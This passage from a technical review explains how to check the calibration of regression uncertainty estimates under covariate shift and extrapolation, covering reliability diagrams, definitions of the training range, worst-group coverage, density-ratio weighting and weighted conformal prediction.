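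He demonstrated the check on the 13,885 molecular energies that he also used to study ENCE. Over the whole set, the mean of Z² was 0.96 and the mean of Z was 0.008, so average calibration was good. The network's inputs describe whole molecules, so he used molecular mass and the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen) as simple stand-ins for them. He plotted Z against each feature with a running average of Z².

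The stated uncertainties were probably too large for molecules lighter than the main group (about 125 to 130 daltons) and slightly too small for heavier ones. They were also too large for molecules with a heteroatom fraction below 0.1. Calibration was good where the data were dense and worse at the margins. All these molecules came from an ordinary test set, so the plots can show where calibration may fail before any shift occurs. If chemists started to use the model mainly on heavier molecules, it would probably become overconfident.

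### The same diagnostics in range and over the full domain

Haußmann and colleagues repeat two diagnostics on different sets of inputs. Their May 2026 review belongs to VERaiPHY, a series on standards for validating machine learning in physics. The example has one input. The training data cover a finite interval, but the researchers also evaluate the models on both sides of it. They compare four methods:

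- a Gaussian process;
- a neural network with conformal prediction intervals;
- a Bayesian neural network, which puts a probability distribution over its weights;
- a repulsive ensemble, in which a training penalty pushes the networks away from giving the same predictions.

The figure's upper row uses only test points inside the training interval, and its lower row uses the full domain. Each row has an interval diagram of observed against nominal coverage on the left and the distribution of pulls on the right. Pulls are the physicists' term for errors divided by the stated standard deviation, like Pernot's Z. If the forecasts are Gaussian and calibrated, the pulls follow a standard normal distribution.

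Inside the training range, all four methods have close to nominal coverage, and their pulls centre on zero with a width of about one. Over the full domain, all four coverage curves clearly depart from the diagonal, and the pull distributions are broader and distorted. The broadening means that errors exceed the stated uncertainties on some of the points outside the training range.

The methods fail for different reasons. The Gaussian process's uncertainty outside the interval depends on its kernel, the function that sets how strongly outcomes at different inputs are related. The conformal intervals take their shape from the underlying network and the held-out data, and their guarantee does not extend to extrapolation. The behaviour of the Bayesian network and the ensemble depends on the architecture, the training objective and the approximation of the weight distribution. An analyst who saw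 only the upper row would have little reason to prefer one method or to distrust any of them.

The lower row is an imperfect check on extrapolation because it includes the in-range points, which raise the coverage curve whenever coverage is better inside the range than outside. Suppose a fifth of the test points lie outside the range, the 95% intervals cover 95% of the points inside, and pooled coverage is 85%. Coverage outside is then only 45%, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85. The curve would also change if the researchers extended the test domain or placed more points in its outer parts. A third row for the outside points alone would avoid the dilution, but it would still depend on how far out they lie.

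### Thresholds and gaps

The training range is easy to see with one input. With several inputs, researchers define it in different ways, so the same test point can be inside the range under one definition and outside it under another.

The simplest definition is a threshold on one physical variable. Lawal and colleagues use one for each of their five extrapolation datasets. They count as outside:

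- concrete older than 28 days;
- buildings with a glazing ratio of 40%, when the training designs stop at 25%;
- the hottest quarter of a power plant's recorded hours;
- yachts above a Froude number (speed relative to hull length) of 0.35;
- ships at 24 to 27 knots, when the training data stop at 21.

Each threshold matches a decision that an engineer might face, and anyone can tell which side of it a new case falls on. However, each threshold depends on only one input. A 20-day specimen with an untested mix counts as inside the training range, even though the model may be extrapolating on the ingredients.

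A threshold also puts 40-day and 365-day specimens in the same group. To see how coverage changes with distance, Lawal and colleagues divide the concrete test specimens into four age bands of about 70 specimens each.

New inputs can also fall between training examples. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, built "gap splits" to test this. They made one split per input variable by sorting the dataset by that variable, holding out the middle third as the test set and using the outer two thirds for training and validation.

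Foong and colleagues tested mean-field variational inference, a common method that approximates a Bayesian neural network by treating its weights as independent. It did well on random splits of standard datasets. On the gap splits of two datasets, one on building energy and one on ship engines, it did about as badly as a network with no weight uncertainty. That network's log-likelihood, a score based on the probability assigned to the observed outcomes, was dozens or hundreds of units lower than the best method's. They did not measure coverage, but a log-likelihood deficit that large is a sign of severe overconfidence.

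They also prove why a simple version of the method fails. Consider a network with one hidden layer, fixed input weights and independent random output weights W_i. Its variance at input x is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[W_i]\,\phi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where a_i(x) is a linear function of the input, φ(a) is the larger of a and 0, and b is a random constant. Each term is a convex function of x, so the sum is convex too. Between two clusters of training points, the variance therefore cannot rise above the larger of its values at the two clusters. Beyond the outermost points it can grow without limit. A network like this could pass a check beyond the edges of the data and still be overconfident in the gap, so an analyst who expects new inputs in both places needs a diagram for each.

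If the outcome does not depend on an input, the model need not be less certain in a gap along that input, and good coverage there would be falsely reassuring. *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) therefore cuts gaps only along inputs that correlate strongly with the outcome. In the concrete data, it uses cement and superplasticizer.

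### Distances, densities and classifiers

Other definitions use all the inputs at once. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, use the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training inputs:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\bar x)},$$

where x̄ is the mean of the training inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. This measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations between inputs. Points with d(x) up to a threshold τ count as inside. The researchers use a gradual transition around τ, so that a small change in an input does not abruptly change the prediction. For a diagram, an analyst can divide the test cases into bands of d(x) instead.

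Distance from the centre works badly if the training data have a gap in the middle. Distances to the nearest training inputs and estimates of how dense the training data are around a point both avoid this. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) reviews several such scores. One uses a point's nearest neighbours to estimate the probability that it is an outlier. Another, for models made of many decision trees, counts how often a new point and a training point end up in the same leaf.

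They also describe a test by Giles Hooker that turns the question into a classification problem. Let P(x) be the density of the training inputs and U(x) a uniform density over the observed ranges. The score is

$$R(x) = \frac{U(x)}{U(x) + P(x)},$$

and a value above 0.5 indicates extrapolation. Since P is unknown, the analyst draws artificial points from the uniform distribution, mixes them with the training inputs and trains a classifier to tell the two apart.

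The result depends on the box chosen for the uniform distribution. With one standard normal input variable and a box from −3 to 3, the score exceeds 0.5 wherever |x| is above 1.32, a region that contains 19% of the training distribution. With a box from −4 to 4, the boundary moves to 1.52 and the share falls to 13%. So the test also marks inputs that are only rare in training, where the shift is overlapping and the training data still carry some information. With many input variables, the artificial points leave much of the space empty and the classifier performs poorly.

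A small example shows how the definitions differ. Suppose the training inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 0.35 and between 0.65 and 1, and there are two test points, one in the gap and one beyond the edge:

| Definition | x = 0.5 | x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the largest training value | inside | outside |
| Standard deviations from the training mean | 0 | 2.1 |
| Distance to the nearest training input | 0.15 | 0.2 |
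| Hooker's score, about 0.41 within the data | 1 | 1 |

The distance from the mean ranks the point in the gap as the most typical input possible, although the training data contain no similar inputs.

Every distance also depends on how it weights the inputs. Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022) argue in *NOMU* that a model's uncertainty should grow with distance from the training inputs, but note that the right metric is often not obvious. In their example, a network learns facial expressions from images. A new background colour may change most of the pixels without making the prediction harder, while a small change around the eyes and mouth may matter a lot. They therefore want inputs that predict the outcome well to count for more in the distance. The same reasoning favours gaps along cement over gaps along an irrelevant variable.

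### The convex hull and high dimensions

The convex hull of the training inputs is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In 2006, Gary King and Langche Zeng defined extrapolation as prediction outside this hull and showed that linear programming can efficiently check whether a point lies inside it. Unlike a threshold on each variable, the hull accounts for combinations of variables. If every concrete mix in the training data with a lot of cement also has a lot of water, a mix with a lot of cement and little water lies outside the hull, even though each amount is within its own range.

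Scholbeck and colleagues point out that the hull may enclose large empty areas. In the example above, 0.5 lies inside the hull because it is the average of 0.3 and 0.7.

With many inputs, the opposite problem appears. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about N training points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point from the same ball falls inside the hull tends to 1 if N is larger than

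$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if N is smaller. With 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

They found the same pattern in real images, using random linear projections to reduce each image to 10, 20 or 30 dimensions. For handwritten digits, the share of test images inside the hull of 50,000 training images was 83%, 12% and 0%, respectively. For a photograph collection with a million training images, it was 81%, 48% and 22%. The problem also affects data that lie on a thin curved surface within the space, because what matters is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data.

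Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating in this sense is a poor guide to how well it generalises. Their test images came from the same source as the training images, and lie outside the hull only because a finite sample does not fill the space, not because the training distribution has no mass there. If an analyst used the hull to split such a test set, the "outside" diagram would describe ordinary test cases and the "inside" diagram would contain almost no cases. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the test becomes useless when there are more input variables than observations.

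*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes a less strict version that enlarges the hull so that nearby points count as inside. An analyst can also measure range only on the few inputs that matter physically. To test any definition, the analyst can apply it to held-out cases from the training distribution. If it places a large share of them outside, it is not separating familiar inputs from new ones.

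### Why groups should depend on inputs and not outcomes

Coverage among the specimens that turned out strongest is misleading for checking forecasts of very strong concrete, because even a perfect forecast would appear to fail. The ideal forecaster's interval μ ± 1.645 covers 90% of outcomes at every state μ, but its coverage can fall below 90% among the highest outcomes, because selecting them favors cases with large positive errors.

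Now consider only cases where the outcome is 3. Given this outcome, the state follows a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The interval covers the outcome when μ lies between 1.355 and 4.645, which has probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4.645-1.5}{0.707}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.355-1.5}{0.707}\right) \approx 1.00 - 0.42 = 0.58.$$

The 90% interval covers 58% of these cases. It covers 98% of cases whose outcome is 0 and 31% of those whose outcome is 4. Coverage is low at high outcomes even though nothing is wrong with the forecasts. An outcome of 3 usually combines a high state with a large positive noise term, so selecting high outcomes also selects cases with unusually large noise.

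A worse forecaster can look better on the same cases. If someone adds 1.5 to every ideal forecast, the resulting 90% intervals cover only 56% of all outcomes, but 98% of the cases where the outcome is 3.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) named the problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated cases. The best forecaster knew the state, another always issued the long-run distribution, and a deliberately bad "extremist" added 2.5 to the best forecast. Their mean absolute errors were 0.64, 0.80 and 2.51 over all cases, but 1.35, 2.04 and 1.16 among the largest 5% of outcomes, where the extremist had the lowest error. Always predicting a disaster is therefore a good strategy if the public judges forecasters only after disasters.

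Grouping by the forecast avoids this problem. The ideal forecaster is auto-calibrated, so its coverage is 90% in every group of cases with the same forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by prediction and comparing each group's average outcome with the prediction. Grouping by input also avoids the problem for a forecaster calibrated at every input, and it can reveal faults in one calibrated only on average.

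Grouping by outcome does less harm when the noise is smaller. In the example, the noise has the same standard deviation as the state. If the noise's standard deviation were a tenth as large, the ideal 90% interval would cover 89% of cases with an equally extreme outcome. A high outcome would then almost always mean a high state, so grouping by outcome would be nearly the same as grouping by input.

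Without noise, the input determines the outcome, so selecting a range of outcomes also selects a set of inputs. Tolloso and colleagues' split of molecular configurations by energy, which is also the outcome, was therefore still a covariate shift. However, a user cannot tell whether a new configuration belongs to the high-energy group without calculating its energy, and calibration in that group may differ from calibration among configurations with a high predicted energy.

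One of Lawal and colleagues' datasets fits this exception less well. It covers the remaining life of aircraft engines, and they group the test cases by actual remaining life, in bands of 25 cycles, because maintenance decisions depend on the last band. An engine's sensors do not determine its remaining life exactly, so some of the difference in coverage between bands would appear even with perfect forecasts. Grouping by predicted life or by cycles already flown would avoid this.

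An analyst who needs outcome bands can instead simulate the coverage a perfect forecast would have in each band. The simulation draws one artificial outcome from each predictive distribution, groups the cases by those outcomes and computes coverage in the same bands. For the ideal forecaster, it gives 58% coverage near an outcome of 3, so an observed 58% there is no evidence of a fault.

### How many points each group needs

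Splitting the data leaves fewer cases per diagram, which increases sampling error. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) suggests hundreds of cases per group for coverage estimates accurate to about a percentage point or two. With 300 cases and 90% intervals, the standard error is 1.7 points. For the bands of about 70 old concrete specimens, it is 3.6 points, which is small enough to detect coverage of 60% but too large to distinguish 87% from 90%.

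Lawal and colleagues accept groups with as few as 15 test points. With 15 points, even a calibrated model's 95% intervals will miss two or more outcomes about 17% of the time, which gives a measured coverage of 87% or less. Estimating the mean of Z² takes more data, because a few large errors can dominate it. Pernot recommends computing confidence intervals by resampling, with at least 100 points per bin. If the errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, it may take 1,000 points per bin to get a 95% confidence interval with accurate coverage.

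Many papers summarise the groups in one number, the coverage gap, which is the average absolute difference between each group's coverage and the nominal level. Braun and colleagues warn that it needs many cases in every group. With groups of 20, even a perfectly calibrated model with 90% intervals has an expected gap of about 5 percentage points. Braun and colleagues also define a version that weights each group by its size, so that tiny groups count less than large ones.

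Broad groups of inputs can hide calibration errors that cancel out, while narrow groups give noisy estimates. For extrapolation, it often makes sense to start with two groups, inside and outside the training range, and divide the outside group by distance only if it has enough cases.

### Worst-group coverage

An average over groups can hide the group that matters, so Lawal and colleagues also report the lowest coverage in any group:

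$$\min_g \; P\big(Y \in \hat C(X) \mid X \text{ in group } g\big).$$

In the worked example, worst-group coverage is 56% for the 90% intervals, compared with 90.1% when the groups are pooled. Worst-group coverage is also a lower bound on average coverage after any shift that changes only how common each group is, and not the inputs within a group, because the new average is a weighted average of the group coverages. In the example, no mix of the two groups can have coverage below 56%. The bound can fail if new inputs lie further out than any in the test set, or cluster in the worst part of a group.

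The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Suppose a model's 90% intervals are calibrated at every input, and an analyst divides 1,000 test cases into 20 groups of 50. The lowest group coverage will average about 81%, and in about 70% of such test sets, at least one group will have coverage of 82% or less. If the analyst reports only the worst group, readers will wrongly conclude that the model is miscalibrated there.

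Zhao and colleagues' definition of group calibration requires the analyst to choose the groups in advance. This means setting the age bands before computing any coverage, without using the errors to choose them. If the results suggest a new group, the analyst can test it on fresh data.

### Searching for the worst group

When nobody knows where a model will fail, analysts can use adversarial group calibration, defined by Zhao and colleagues. It requires the PIT values to be close to uniform within every set of inputs that has probability at least δ. This is stronger than group calibration because the groups are not fixed in advance. As with calibration at every input, no finite dataset can confirm it for a model with fixed forecasts, so analysts search a limited collection of groups instead.

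*Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) plots the calibration error of the worst group against the group's size as a share of the test set. The error tends to rise as groups get smaller, partly because small samples are noisy, so the curve needs to be compared with that of a calibrated model. Groups drawn at random from the test cases would be poor at revealing extrapolation faults. In the worked example, about 20% of the points in a large random group would lie outside the training range, as in the full test set, so the group would look almost the same as the pooled data.

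Worst-slab coverage uses groups defined by inputs. A slab is the set of inputs between two parallel boundaries,

$$\{x : a \le v^\top x \le b\},$$

where v is a direction in the input space. If v points along age, for instance, the slab might be all specimens from 90 to 365 days old. The search tries many random directions and finds the slab with the lowest coverage among those that contain at least a set share of the cases. Braun and colleagues note that it exaggerates faults when the test set is small, and that it suits categorical inputs poorly.

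Researchers disagree about how to handle the exaggeration. *TabReliBench* (2026) uses half the test data to find the worst slab and the other half to measure its coverage. *Colorful Pinball* also separates the two steps, for example by using a quarter of the data for the search. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) compares this approach with using the same data for both steps, and relies mainly on the same-data version because it reveals potential coverage problems more effectively. But the same-data version also flags problems that don't exist, so although it can suggest where to look, a claim that a model undercovers in some region needs coverage measured on separate data.

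Braun and colleagues train a classifier to predict coverage, which also lets them search for regions where coverage is faulty. They keep the search separate from the measurement by cross-validation, dividing the labelled test cases into several parts and making the predictions for each part with a classifier trained on the others. With a suitable measure of error, the classifier's expected advantage over a constant prediction is a lower bound on the average absolute gap between the coverage at each input and the nominal level. In the worked example, that gap is 13.7 percentage points, although pooled coverage is off by only 0.1. A classifier that learned to distinguish inputs inside the training range from those outside it would detect the full gap. Fixed groups are equivalent to a simple classifier that predicts one probability per group. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, modern classifiers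 had much greater statistical power to detect faults than fixed groups did.

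## Estimating calibration on shifted inputs without their labels

Separate diagrams require outcomes from every group, but an analyst often has none for the new inputs. For example, a builder's order book lists the mix and required age of each batch months before anyone can test the concrete. The analyst then has inputs and outcomes for held-out cases from the training distribution, but only inputs for the new cases. Under an overlapping shift, these data are enough to estimate the reliability curve on the new inputs.

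### The weighted reliability diagram

The weighted version of the quantile diagram counts each held-out case in proportion to its density ratio w(x), instead of equally:

$$\hat C_w(p) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{F_{x_i}(y_i) \le p\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

Take five held-out specimens:

| Density ratio | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT value | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

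Three of the five PIT values are at most 0.9, so the ordinary diagram passes through (0.9, 0.6). Those three specimens have a total weight of only 1 out of 5, so the weighted diagram passes through (0.9, 0.2). Most new orders resemble the last specimen, which was much stronger than the model predicted.

The weighted share estimates the shifted curve because covariate shift does not change c(x,p), the probability that the outcome at input x lies at or below the forecast's p quantile. Therefore

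$$C_Q(p) = \int c(x,p)\,dQ_X(x) = \int c(x,p)\,w(x)\,dP_X(x) = \mathrm{E}_P\big[w(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{F_X(Y) \le p\}\big].$$

The density ratio turns an average over the new inputs into a weighted average over the training inputs, which is possible only under an overlapping shift. The indicator can then replace c(x,p) because its average at each input is c(x,p). Because the weighted sum is divided by the sum of the weights, the analyst needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor.

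The climatological forecaster's diagram lies exactly on the diagonal on the original data, but its 90% intervals cover only 59% of outcomes when the state's distribution shifts to N(2,1). A diagram that weights labelled cases from the original distribution by the density ratio exp(2μ − 2) would show this drop in coverage, given enough cases, without any outcomes from the shifted distribution.

### Origins in classification

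Researchers first used these weights to recalibrate classifiers. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, proved the same identity for a calibration loss, whose average on the new data equals its average on the old data weighted by the density ratio. In a synthetic example, they recalibrated a classifier on the original distribution and then shifted the inputs. Among new cases with a predicted probability of 70% to 80%, nearly 100% were positive. Recalibrating with the true density ratios as weights brought the reliability diagram much closer to the diagonal. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed a similar method and bounded the error that comes from estimating the weights.

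Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, studied the weighted frequency itself. If the density ratio always lies between L and U, and there are B bins and n labelled cases, the error in every bin is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{U}{L}\right)^2 \sqrt{\frac{B \ln B}{n}}.$$

They also simulated a shift with three inputs, using 7,840 labelled cases to recalibrate a classifier and 28,000 new cases to test it. The average calibration error was 0.023 before recalibration. Ordinary recalibration, which ignored the shift, raised it to 0.047, while weighted recalibration lowered it to 0.017. Weighting helped even though the theorem gave no guarantee here, since the ratio ranged from 0 to 8 and U/L was therefore unbounded.

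The identity also applies to regression because it holds for any function of the input and the outcome, including the indicator that a PIT value is at most p. Each point on the quantile diagram uses the weights of all cases. A classifier's diagram instead groups cases by stated probability, so each bin depends only on the weights of its own cases. Variance-binned and CORP diagrams also group cases, so a few cases with large weights can dominate a bin even when the weights look acceptable overall.

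### Estimating the density ratio

In practice the analyst must estimate the ratio from the two sets of inputs. One way is to train a classifier to tell them apart, as Tibshirani and colleagues describe. Label the old inputs 0 and the new inputs 1, and let p̂(x) be the classifier's estimated probability that x is new. The odds

$$\hat w(x) = \frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}$$

estimate the density ratio up to a constant. An input that the classifier considers 75% likely to be new gets three times the weight of one it considers 50% likely to be new.

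Small errors in p̂ change the weights most where p̂ is close to 1. Tibshirani and colleagues used a random forest as the classifier and found that p̂ was exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which gives an infinite weight. They therefore restricted p̂ to between 0.01 and 0.99, which caps the odds at 99. Park and colleagues show that if the ratio never exceeds U, the mean squared error of the weights is at most 2(1 + U)⁴ times the classifier's excess squared error. For U = 10, that factor is about 29,000.

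Direct estimators skip the classifier. Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF), which Gupta and colleagues used, models the ratio as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions and minimises its average squared distance from the true ratio. The true ratio is unknown, but

$$\mathrm{E}_P\big[(\hat w(X) - w(X))^2\big] = \mathrm{E}_P\big[\hat w(X)^2\big] - 2\,\mathrm{E}_Q\big[\hat w(X)\big] + \text{constant},$$

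and the analyst can estimate both remaining averages from inputs alone.

Many of these guarantees assume a bounded density ratio. The ratio between two Gaussian distributions with equal variance and different means has no upper bound, even though their supports overlap. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimators for such cases.

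The analyst must also choose which variables enter the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if the shift comes entirely from one variable, the ratio for that variable is enough. If new orders differ from old ones only in age, with the same distribution of mixes at each age, the analyst can estimate a ratio in age alone. Some variables can be left out even if they shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that a classifier can stay calibrated under a large covariate shift if the average true probability among cases with the same stated probability does not change. Likewise, in regression, weighting by a variable unrelated to the model's calibration corrects nothing and makes the estimate noisier.

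### Effective sample size

Unequal weights reduce the information in a sample. The usual measure is the effective sample size (ESS),

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one case has nearly all the weight. The five specimens above have an ESS of 25/10.4, or 2.4.

Suppose one input moves from N(0,1) to N(k,1). The density ratio is exp(kx − k²/2), which has a mean of 1 and a mean square of exp(k²) under the training distribution. In a large sample, the ESS is therefore about n·exp(−k²). The table gives the ESS for 1,000 labelled cases and the approximate standard error of an estimated coverage of 90%.

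| Shift k | Effective fraction | 1,000 cases count as | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 78% | 779 | 1.1 points |
| 1 | 37% | 368 | 1.6 points |
| 1.5 | 11% | 105 | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 2% | 18 | 7.0 points |

When several independent inputs shift, each reduces the effective sample size by its own factor, and the factors multiply. If four inputs each move by one standard deviation, the remaining fraction is exp(−4), or about 2%, the same as for a single input that moves by two standard deviations. This is another reason to leave out variables that do not affect calibration.

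The ESS is a rule of thumb, but it has worked well in tests. Tibshirani and colleagues compared weighted intervals with unweighted ones calibrated on a number of cases equal to the ESS. Over 5,000 random splits of an aerofoil noise dataset, the two had almost the same spread of coverage. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, found the same for full predictive distributions.

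For severe shifts, however, the ESS computed from a sample can be too high. The largest of 1,000 draws from N(0,1) is typically about 3.2, and about 11% of N(2,1) lies above that. The sample is missing these inputs, which would have had the largest weights, so the formula typically gives an ESS of several dozen instead of 18. The climatological forecaster also has its lowest coverage on the missing inputs, so the weighted diagram will usually make it look better calibrated than it is.

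The error shrinks more slowly with more data when very large weights are common. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers weights whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly like t^(−p), with p between 1 and 2. The error then shrinks like n^(−(1 − 1/p)) instead of n^(−1/2). For p = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four.

### Weighted conformal prediction and abstention

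Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to build intervals. For a new input x, each held-out error i gets the probability

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new input's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an error of infinity. The half-width of a 95% interval is the smallest error at which the accumulated probability reaches 95%. The infinite error stands in for the new case's own error, which nobody has observed.

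If the new input's share of the total weight exceeds 5%, the finite errors account for less than 95%, so the interval is infinite. This happens when w(x) is more than 1/19 of the sum of the held-out weights. With equal weights, it happens when there are fewer than 19 held-out cases. An infinite interval contains every possible outcome, so it amounts to an abstention.

In the Gaussian example with k = 2 and 1,000 held-out cases, the method abstains on roughly one new input in six. With 100 held-out cases, it abstains on more than half of new inputs. It abstains on the inputs furthest from the training data, because those have the largest weights.

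On the aerofoil data, Tibshirani and colleagues shifted the test inputs by resampling them with known weights. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true density ratio and to 91.0% with a ratio estimated by either logistic regression or a random forest. The example favours logistic regression because the logarithm of the true ratio was a linear function of the inputs. Jonkers and colleagues extended the method to whole predictive distributions. In their simulations, the PIT values of shifted cases were uniform with weighting but not without it. They conjecture that this holds in general.

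The coverage guarantee, like that of split conformal prediction, holds only on average over held-out samples and new inputs, as *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes for the case where the ratio is known. Every abstention also counts as a success. If a method with 95% coverage abstains on half of the new inputs, its finite intervals may contain as few as 90% of their outcomes. If it abstains on 95% or more, the guarantee can hold even if every finite interval misses. Coverage among answered cases is therefore hard to interpret without the abstention rate.

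### An audit on engineering data

Lawal and colleagues audited weighted conformal prediction on seven datasets, each with a milder and a harder shift. They applied it to 95% intervals from a quantile model and estimated the ratio with logistic regression. In the table, coverage is measured only on inputs where the method gave a finite interval, and all figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset | ESS, milder | Abstained, milder | Coverage, milder | ESS, harder | Abstained, harder | Coverage, harder |
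|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 0.95 | 60 | 97% | 0.67 |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% | 0.94 | 47 | 100% | none |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 0.97 | 46 | 95% | 0.93 |
| Yachts | 7 | 76% | 0.90 | 10 | 100% | none |
| Ships | 130 | 0% | 0.94 | 86 | 100% | none |
| Aircraft engines | 203 | 1% | 0.96 | 367 | 37% | 0.97 |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 0.97 | 33 | 68% | 0.95 |

Under the milder shifts, the method abstained on at most 1% of inputs in the four datasets with an ESS above 120, and on 26% to 76% in the three with a lower ESS. Having too few cases causes abstention even without a shift. On unshifted yacht data, with an ESS of 19, the method abstained on 31% of inputs.

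Errors in the estimated ratio did not explain the abstentions. Lawal and colleagues had constructed the milder shift for six of the datasets from a known formula, so they could repeat the calibration with exact weights. With exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of inputs instead of 26%, and coverage was 0.94 instead of 0.95. Most of the difference came from the concrete dataset, where exact weights lowered the ESS from 38 to 28, probably because the logistic regression penalised large coefficients, which makes the estimated weights more equal. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* proves that estimated weights can give a less variable result than true ones when the held-out inputs are also used to fit the ratio. Lawal and colleagues fitted the ratio on other inputs, so that theorem does not directly explain their result.

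Under the harder shifts, the method abstained on 85% of inputs on average, and on 98% in the five extrapolation datasets. On the concrete data, it gave finite intervals for about eight old specimens per run, and these covered only 67% of the outcomes. Over the five runs, about 13 of some 40 intervals missed, where a calibrated method would miss about two. The runs drew on the same 281 old specimens, so the intervals are not independent, but the shortfall in coverage is large.

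The ESS did not reveal extrapolation. For concrete it was higher under extrapolation (60) than under the overlapping shift (38), and for ships it was 86 even though weighted conformal prediction abstained on every new input. The ESS depends only on the relative sizes of the held-out weights. When the classifier can easily separate old inputs from new ones, all the held-out cases get small weights, which can be fairly equal, so the ESS can be high. Weighted conformal prediction detects the problem because it also uses the new input's weight. A weighted reliability diagram does not use that weight, so it can show a smooth curve that describes none of the new inputs. An analyst can reduce the risk of being misled by also reporting how often weighted conformal prediction would abstain on the new inputs.

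### Extrapolation and conditional shift

Under extrapolation there are no labelled cases to weight, so the analyst can only bound the result. If a share ε of the new inputs lies outside the training range, the shifted curve is

$$C_Q(p) = (1-\varepsilon)\,C_{\text{in}}(p) + \varepsilon\,C_{\text{out}}(p),$$

where weighting can estimate C_in but C_out could be anything from 0 to 1. The same formula applies to coverage. If 20% of new inputs are outside the range and the weighted coverage of the 90% intervals inside it is 90%, overall coverage could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. If all the new inputs are outside, the labelled data say nothing about coverage.

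Conditional shift breaks a different step of the derivation because it changes c(x,p) itself. Suppose the ideal forecaster issues N(μ,1) and the distribution of states stays the same, but outcomes now follow N(μ + 1, 1). Every density ratio is 1, the ESS equals n, and the weighted diagram lies on the diagonal, but the 90% intervals cover only 74% of outcomes. Lawal and colleagues' sensor data contain a change of this kind. Weighted conformal prediction covered 0.95 of the winter outcomes for which it gave finite intervals, but the method did not guarantee that coverage.

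### What a few new outcomes add

Lawal and colleagues list three sources of assurance beyond the training data: physical constraints on the outcome, a small number of labelled measurements from the new conditions, and abstaining and leaving the matter to engineering judgement. Only the labelled measurements allow a direct check of calibration.

Outcomes measured at randomly chosen new inputs give a valid calibration check without a density ratio, even under extrapolation or conditional shift. In the Gaussian example with k = 2, 18 new outcomes give about as much precision as 1,000 reweighted old ones.

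Thirty new outcomes are enough to detect a serious failure. If the 90% intervals are calibrated, seven or more of the 30 outcomes will fall outside them only about 2.6% of the time. If coverage has fallen to 59%, as it has for the climatological forecaster, there will be at least seven misses about 99% of the time. A fall to 85% is much harder to detect, since it produces seven or more misses only about 15% of the time.

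New measurements are most useful where weighting gives no information. If 20% of new inputs lie outside the training range, the analyst can use weights for the other 80% and test 30 cases chosen at random from the 20%. The standard error of coverage among the outside cases is at most about 9 points, which adds less than 2 points to the standard error of overall coverage. If the analyst instead tests only the specimens that are easiest to obtain, such as concrete just past 28 days old, the result may not hold for concrete that is a year old.

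## Coverage, interval width and scores reported beside the diagram

Papers that compare many models on many datasets rarely have room for a diagram for each model and dataset, so they report numbers. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) describes a routine that José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams introduced in 2015 and many later papers copied. The routine splits each of ten public datasets, including the concrete data, at random into 90% training and 10% test cases, repeats this 20 times, and reports the average root mean squared error (RMSE) and log-likelihood. Random splits contain no shift, and neither number measures coverage. Studies of shifted data usually add coverage at one nominal level, interval width, and a score that combines the two.

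### Coverage and width

For n test cases with prediction intervals from l_i to u_i,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}, \qquad \text{mean width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-l_i).$$

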